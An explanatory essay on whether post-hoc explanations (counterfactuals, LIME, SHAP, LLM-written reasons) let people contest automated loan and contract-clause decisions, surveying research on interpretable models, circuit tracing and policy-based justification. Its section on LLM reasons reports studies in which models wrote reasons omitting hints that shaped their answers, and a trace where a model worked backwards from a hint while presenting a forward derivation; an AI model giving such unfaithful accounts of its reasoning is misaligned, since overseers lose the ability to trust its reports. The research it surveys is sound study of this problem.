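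The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, so a justification alone wouldn't satisfy it. Technical evidence can help check a company's explanation. If the bank gives the 46% figure as its reason, but lowering the figure to 30% leaves the model's score unchanged, the model didn't refuse the loan for that reason.

### Errors somewhere nearby

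Another objection is that explanations don't give people good enough grounds to get a decision reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by the lender's own standards. They define four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | Meaning for a refused loan |
|---|---|
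| Normatively contestable | The applicant would in fact have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | Given correct data on the features the lender uses, the applicant's true probability of repaying is above the lender's threshold |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender's system decides wrongly for at least one possible applicant with similar data |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for at least one possible applicant with similar data |

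Only the first two are about this applicant's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors can establish only the lower two, even if the applicant checks them against a correct intuition about how lending should work.

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.65. It refuses someone who earns €40,000, and the counterfactual explanation is that €40,100 would have been enough. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the applicant at €40,100 rather than refusing the one at €40,000.

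With LIME, the applicant might find that income has a negative coefficient, although people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. These invented figures would produce that conflict:

| Income | Model's probability of repayment | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| €38,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| €40,000 (applicant) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| €42,000 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The model has the direction wrong, but its estimate for the applicant is exactly right, and all three refusals are correct. The proof also requires LIME's simple model to fit the real one closely enough, because otherwise the negative coefficient might come from LIME's own error.

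The result for Anchors concerns conflicts between rules. An applicant might believe that a very high salary is enough for approval, while the anchor is a rule that people with large debts get refused. If enough similar applicants meet both conditions, the system must be refusing some of them wrongly. This result is less useful than the other two because, if a high salary really is enough, an applicant who has one can contest the refusal without the anchor.

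Most models make errors somewhere, so finding an error near an applicant's case is little reason to reverse that particular decision. The proofs don't cover SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to have the same limit. SHAP probably has it too, since its scores don't guarantee even the direction in which the output changes near the applicant.

### Three kinds of evidence about the decision

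Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Either the refusals or the approvals are wrong, so the estimated chance that a model trained this way is wrong about this applicant is at least 30%.

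This is useful, but the lender could reply that most of the models agreed with its decision. A split vote seems a better reason for a human review than for an automatic reversal. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because all 100 models could have learned the same mistake from the same training data.

The second kind is incorrect data, which is more decisive. For example, a court judgment in the applicant's file might belong to someone with the same name. If the model would have approved the applicant without that judgment, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Applicants need to see their data to find such errors, and they need to be able to run the model with corrected values to learn whether an error affected the decision.

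The third kind is a fact that the model didn't use and that would overturn the decision. A student accused of cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A supplier could point to a definition elsewhere in the contract that narrows the exclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions are the best possible given the available facts, having more facts doesn't lead to more wrong decisions on average. In practice, lenders don't have models that account for every fact an applicant might bring, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

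They say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence, and that explanations from methods like LIME should not count as an adequate effort to comply. This goes further than the CJEU, which suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that something close to a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also doubt that counterfactual explanations are enough for contesting decisions, but they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. This lower standard makes explanations more useful, but it can't be too low, because if any nearby error were enough, nearly everyone would be entitled to a review.

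Their strongest case for counterfactuals is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that fact may be enough to contest the decision. It concerns the applicant's own case, and it matters even if some smaller change would also have led to an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such ethical grounds, so the two papers don't conflict here.

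Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. Changing only race or only sex might not alter the decision, even when changing both would. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations of changes to try, and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could leave out the damaging ones.

Counterfactuals work less well for other errors. Huang and Grote imagine a model that classifies Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose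 the error only if it happened to mention that ratio, and showing her the data would be simpler.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own "what if" queries, with help from case workers who know the subject and the model. Queries would have to be limited, because too many could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. They accept that this would be expensive and leave open how much cost is reasonable.

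### When the explaining party has an interest

A bank that explains a refusal may be giving the applicant material for a lawsuit. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish this situation from cooperative ones, such as developers looking for faults in their own model. Developers want the most revealing explanation. The bank would prefer one that is hard to challenge, and it has four ways to influence the result:

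- **The method.** For one person's predicted income, SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals put the ninth feature first. In a credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- **The settings.** LIME's weights are one example.
- **The model.** Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values differed for a case on which they agreed.
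- **The reference data.** For SHAP, this means the people with whom it compares the applicant.

The bank can benefit from these choices without lying. It can compute several explanations, each correct by its own definition, and send the easiest one to defend. US credit rules already allow this kind of choice between two comparison groups. Developers can also train models to produce misleading explanations.

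Bordt and colleagues doubt that outside testing would solve the problem. They argue that an examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner with enough access to do more should test the decisions directly. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims in adversarial settings.

That seems too strong for an organisation that gives up some control over how its attributions are produced. If a regulator or outside auditor chose the method, settings and reference data before any decisions were made, the bank couldn't pick a convenient explanation for each applicant. The bank would still choose the model, and the attribution would still be only one of several defensible ones. But it would be better evidence than an attribution the bank selected after seeing the complaint.

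### Ten items for the flagged clause

Whoever makes these choices needs to record them. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It isn't an agreed standard, and its authors wrote it for research, but a company could use it for a compliance file. These entries are for the Shapley values of the flagged clause:

| Item | Entry in the file |
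|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The classifier's version and training data. The scores explain the output of 0.60, not the flag at 0.50. |
| 2. Features and display | Three phrases. Colours distinguish positive from negative scores. |
| 3. Reference | An empty clause, which scores 0.10. |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | The phrase is deleted and nothing replaces it. |
| 5. Path or sampling | All eight combinations of phrases, in all six orders. |
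| 6. Mathematical properties | The scores add up to 0.50, the difference from the reference. They don't guarantee what other wording would do. |
| 7. Approximation | None, so there is no random seed to record. |
| 8. Sanity check | Not yet done. The company should replace the model's weights with random numbers and confirm that the scores change. |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | The scores predict the effect of every possible deletion to within 0.167. Stability is not yet tested. |
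| 10. Known weaknesses | The phrases interact, deletion leaves ungrammatical text, and the model can't see definitions elsewhere in the contract. |

The gaps in items 8 and 9 are useful because a reviewer who saw only the coloured clause would not know that nobody had run these checks. The last item can also prevent a misreading. In Sarpong and Commey's own example of a credit model, it lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, so the scores may understate their joint effect.

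To show compliance, a company would need to add who chose the settings and whether they did so before seeing the result. It would also need to attach the contract policy, since none of the ten items covers whether the company should have objected to the clause.

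## What evidence supports a decision better than an attribution?

An organisation that has to defend a decision can use four other kinds of evidence, which support different claims:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | How the output changes after a stated edit | A run of the model for each edit | The edits are unrealistic or too few |
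| Interpretable model | How the parts of the calculation add up to the output | Building another model, sometimes a less accurate one | People can't tell what the parts mean |
| Reasons written by a language model | An account that people can check against the text | Almost nothing | The account omits something that affected the output |
| Justification under the policy | That the decision follows from the clause and the policy | A reviewer's time, or the work of writing rules | It covers only the cases that somebody reviewed |

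### Testing the model directly

In the invented example, removing phrase B ("for any loss whatsoever") lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.30 and clears the flag, while removing phrase C ("save as required by law") raises the score to 0.90. Anyone with the same model can reproduce these results, which don't depend on a reference input or a rule for dividing credit. The theorem about complete and linear methods is another reason to query the model directly.

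But each result covers only the edit tested, and a supplier is unlikely to send back a clause with words missing. The company should test wordings it might receive, such as "accepts liability up to the contract price". It can take these from its playbook and past contracts.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe three bad ways to edit a model's input. Changing one feature at a time misses interactions between features. Inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, can produce nonsense, and one earlier method gave them medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. A change that is too large tests something else, so if a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, asking it to compare a pea with a dollar bill mostly tests its information about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues instead used real records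 that differed from the original in at most two features. A lender could do this with past applications, although an unusual applicant may have few close matches.

The number of edits needed depends on the claim. One edit is enough to show that this flag depended on phrase B. Testing every phrase and every pair of phrases in a clause with 30 phrases takes 30 + 435 = 465 runs. To show that the supplier's name doesn't matter, the company could substitute names drawn at random from its list of suppliers. If the flag stays in place after each of 59 substitutions, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the names on the list would remove the flag, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

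Harmless changes to wording can also alter a language model's answer, so these models need an extra check. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, reworded a legal question without changing its meaning, and five models changed their verdicts in 14% to 23% of cases. So if a model's flag disappears when someone deletes a phrase, the loss of that phrase's meaning may not be the reason. The evidence that the exclusion of liability caused the flag is much better if the flag remains in 20 harmless rewordings and disappears in 20 versions without the exclusion.

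A language model can also propose the edit, but its proposal is a guess until someone checks whether the edited text reverses the model's own prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests proposals this way.

### Models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start, because explaining opaque ones afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model, and that most people don't try to build an interpretable one.

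The clause classifier supports her argument. A scorecard could give 4 points for phrase A ("accepts no liability"), 2 for B and −1 for C, and flag any clause with at least 4 points. The full clause gets 5, so it is flagged. Of the eight possible combinations of phrases, the scorecard flags the same three as the classifier, even though only the classifier's scores include interactions between phrases. A lawyer can see the whole calculation and object to the −1 for C.

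The usual objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate, and a less accurate model also harms people. Developers can find out whether accuracy suffers on a particular task by building both an interpretable model and a black-box model and comparing them.

The objection about text is harder to answer. A contract can exclude liability with "shall not be responsible for" or "bears no risk of", or by referring to another clause. Something has to recognise all of these as phrase A before the scorecard can add the points. If a neural network does that, people can't follow how it recognised the wording, even though they can follow how the points were added.

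Some researchers have therefore changed the neural network itself. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and similar models so that each output is an exact sum of contributions from the input tokens. They removed the constant terms, which belong to no token, and replaced each linear step with

ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

Here x is the input vector, ŵ is a weight vector of length 1, and the cosine is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. With B = 1.5, a cosine of 0.81 reduces the result by a tenth, and a cosine of 0.25 halves it. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task.

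The conversion lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on film reviews and by less on news topics and hate speech. Wang and colleagues then measured comprehensiveness as the average fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, after masking between 10% and 90% of the tokens:

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, ordinary BERT | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
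| LIME, ordinary BERT | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
| Sampled Shapley values, ordinary BERT | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Built-in, converted BERT | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 |

Some of the difference may come from how the two models react to missing words. Wang and colleagues also ran a test that removes no words, in which they joined passages from different categories and measured how much of the credit for each category went to the right passage. The built-in explanations scored 5 points higher than Shapley values on news and 10 points higher on hate speech, but about a point lower on film reviews. Five annotators also found the built-in explanations easier to understand than those from three strong post-hoc methods.

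An interpretable model can still learn a bad rule. Among test posts containing the word "black", 49% had a toxic label. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, compared with 57% for the converted model and 74% for a version with B = 2.5. An accurate explanation helps developers find such a fault but doesn't correct it. The weights also change with every input, so a supplier can't tell from the contributions what effect different wording would have.

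Madsen and colleagues built interpretability into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, a layer splits the model's internal vector into concepts with human-readable labels, concepts learned without labels, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the score for each possible output token.

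After the model was trained to follow instructions, the concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the labelled ones alone account for less. Each prediction can use up to 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled ones. The layer also doesn't explain why a concept became active, which depends on the transformer below it. Madsen and colleagues accept this and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

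Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Afterwards, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five such models averaged 45.4%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so these gaps don't measure how much interpretability itself lowers performance. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, adding the concept layer had a small effect on how performance improved with computation. Madsen and colleagues think the approach could work for frontier models, but all the models in these comparisons are far behind today's best.

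### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can give a written reason with every classification. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), which evaluates open models for legal document review, the model returns an explanation and then classifies a statement as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the document. A lawyer can quickly compare the explanation with the document, but the comparison doesn't show whether the explanation describes what produced the classification.

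Early evidence showed that a model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option for every example question was in the same position. The models often chose that position for a new question even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

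In a 2025 Anthropic study, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by putting a hint about the answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although the models would often have answered differently without it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is reasonable, since every short explanation leaves something out, but some omissions matter more. If a note in the file saying "Legal has already approved this supplier" changed the verdict on a clause, the reviewing lawyer would need to know.

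Mayne and colleagues found better results in 2026. They gave a model a case and recorded its answer and explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

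The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations achieve, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. Across 18 models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

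But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Running the second case revealed an inconsistency that the first explanation alone would not have shown.

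Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a model's legal verdicts depend on the authority it cites. In the contract test, they asked six open models whether a confidentiality agreement contained a particular obligation, and then whether it contained an unrelated one. The models cited the right authority in 67% to 100% of answers across the contract and court tasks, but their contract verdicts changed in only 43% to 50% of cases when the obligation changed.

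Sometimes the verdict should stay the same, because the correct answer is "no" for both obligations. In the 12 of 30 cases where the correct answers differed, the verdicts changed 50% to 67% of the time. An unchanged verdict in those cases must be wrong for one of the obligations, so the test partly measures ordinary mistakes. The samples are also small, and the models are much less capable than the best ones. Even so, a correct citation is weak evidence that the verdict depended on the cited text.

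*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking for reasons can also affect the decision. If a company gets the verdict in one run and asks for reasons in another, the reasons may explain a decision it never used. The company should take both from the same run, then test the stated reason by changing the text it cites.

### Tracing the model's computation

Researchers can sometimes check a model's written reasons against its internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes one method, circuit tracing. It replaces parts of the model with an approximation made of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and draws a graph linking these features for one prompt. The weight of each link is one feature's activity multiplied by its influence on the next.

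Barez and colleagues describe two traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation. In the first, the model added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for approximate sums, but its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying. In the second, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4 and including that value in its written derivation.

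Tracing can expose a false account of a single answer, but it isn't ready for routine use as a record of decisions. The graph it produces describes an approximation of the model. *ADAG* (2026) notes that intervening on internal components takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use estimates based on gradients, which take less. People also have to work out what the graph's features mean. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of that work, but its test covered one model and 15 reference graphs. A company that uses a closed model through an API can't trace it.

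Probes take less work. A probe is a small classifier used to detect particular information in a model's internal numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes predicted this as well as a language model that read all the reasoning afterwards. Madsen and colleagues caution that a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. If a flag is disputed, a probe or trace might suggest that the supplier's name contributed to it, and the company could then change the name and see whether the flag disappears.

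### True reasons that don't help

An explanation can correctly state why a request was denied and still give bad advice. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied requests denied by rule systems, where language models wrote only the explanations. Because the rules were known, Arunkumar could calculate exactly which changes would reverse each denial.

In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

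Deleting either A or B clears the flag on the invented clause, but the family must overcome two separate obstacles. An explanation can therefore help someone change the outcome only if it includes something they can change about each independent reason for the refusal.

Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven rule systems, covering benefits, student aid and access to computer systems. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. On denials selected for having several reasons, the frontier models passed 92% to 99% of the time, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23% to 70% of the time. When a denial had four or more independent reasons, the frontier models' average fell to 84%.

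Checking whether the stated reasons were true was about as good as guessing at separating explanations that passed from those that failed (AUROC 0.49). When Arunkumar asked a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work, its answers separated them with an AUROC of 0.97.

The pass rates are generous because an explanation can pass without specifying which change to make. In another test, 13 models wrote explanations to the person who had made the request, and Arunkumar applied exactly the changes they proposed. Only 8% to 56% of the explanations led to approval, depending on the model.

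Asking for every rule behind the denial helped all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time. Three small models passed 95% of the time on average when Arunkumar gave them a complete list of reasons calculated from the rules. The rule systems are simplified versions of real ones, but the remedy seems sound. Software that already applies exact rules can supply the reasons, and the language model only has to put them into plain words.

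### Justifying the decision under the policy

A company can do the same with contracts, even if an opaque model flags the clauses, by having a lawyer or a rule engine apply the written policy to the quoted clause and record the reasons. For the invented clause, the record might read: "The clause excludes all liability for any loss. Our policy forbids this unless the supplier is insured for the loss. The supplier has shown no insurance, so we reject the clause."

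Anyone with the contract and the policy can check each step, and the clause breaks the policy whatever caused the flag.

A reviewer's justification supports a decision only if the reviewer really makes that decision. A lawyer who finds a reason to support every flag the model raises is leaving the decision to the model. A justification also can't replace the explanation that the GDPR requires from a lender that relies heavily on a score.

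Policies usually have exceptions. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how to represent a court precedent as three rules, one for each side and one that determines which prevails. The invented policy has the same form. One rule rejects exclusions of liability, another accepts them if the supplier has insurance, and the third gives priority to the insurance rule. A supplier with insurance can tell from these rules exactly what to prove, without knowing anything about the model.

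A rule engine applies such rules consistently, but somebody has to translate the contract into a form it can use. *Know Your Limits* (2026) used strict logic to relabel questions about confidentiality agreements and found that many legally sound conclusions depended on assumptions missing from the contract. For the invented clause, one such assumption might be that "any loss" includes loss caused by negligence. Language models' translations were often incorrect or incomplete. The paper recommends showing reviewers the few assumptions behind each conclusion, which would be quicker to check than the whole translation.

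Justifications for rejecting flagged clauses don't reveal the clauses the model missed. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 clauses break its policy, and the model flags 90 clauses, 60 of them correctly. The lawyers can write a sound justification for all 60 rejections while the other 40 bad clauses go unread. Reviewing a random 100 of the 910 unflagged clauses would turn up about four bad ones, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%.

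Justifications can also hide bias in what the model flags. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded money back from families it had wrongly flagged.

Careful review would have protected many of those families from false accusations, but not from unequal scrutiny. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, and 100 in each have claimed too much. If a system picks 200 files at random from one group and 100 from the other, reviewers will find about 20 overpayments in the first group and 10 in the second. They could justify every demand for repayment, even though people in the first group are twice as likely to face one for the same mistake. An auditor could find the difference by comparing how often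 the system selects each group and reviewing a random sample of the files it left out.
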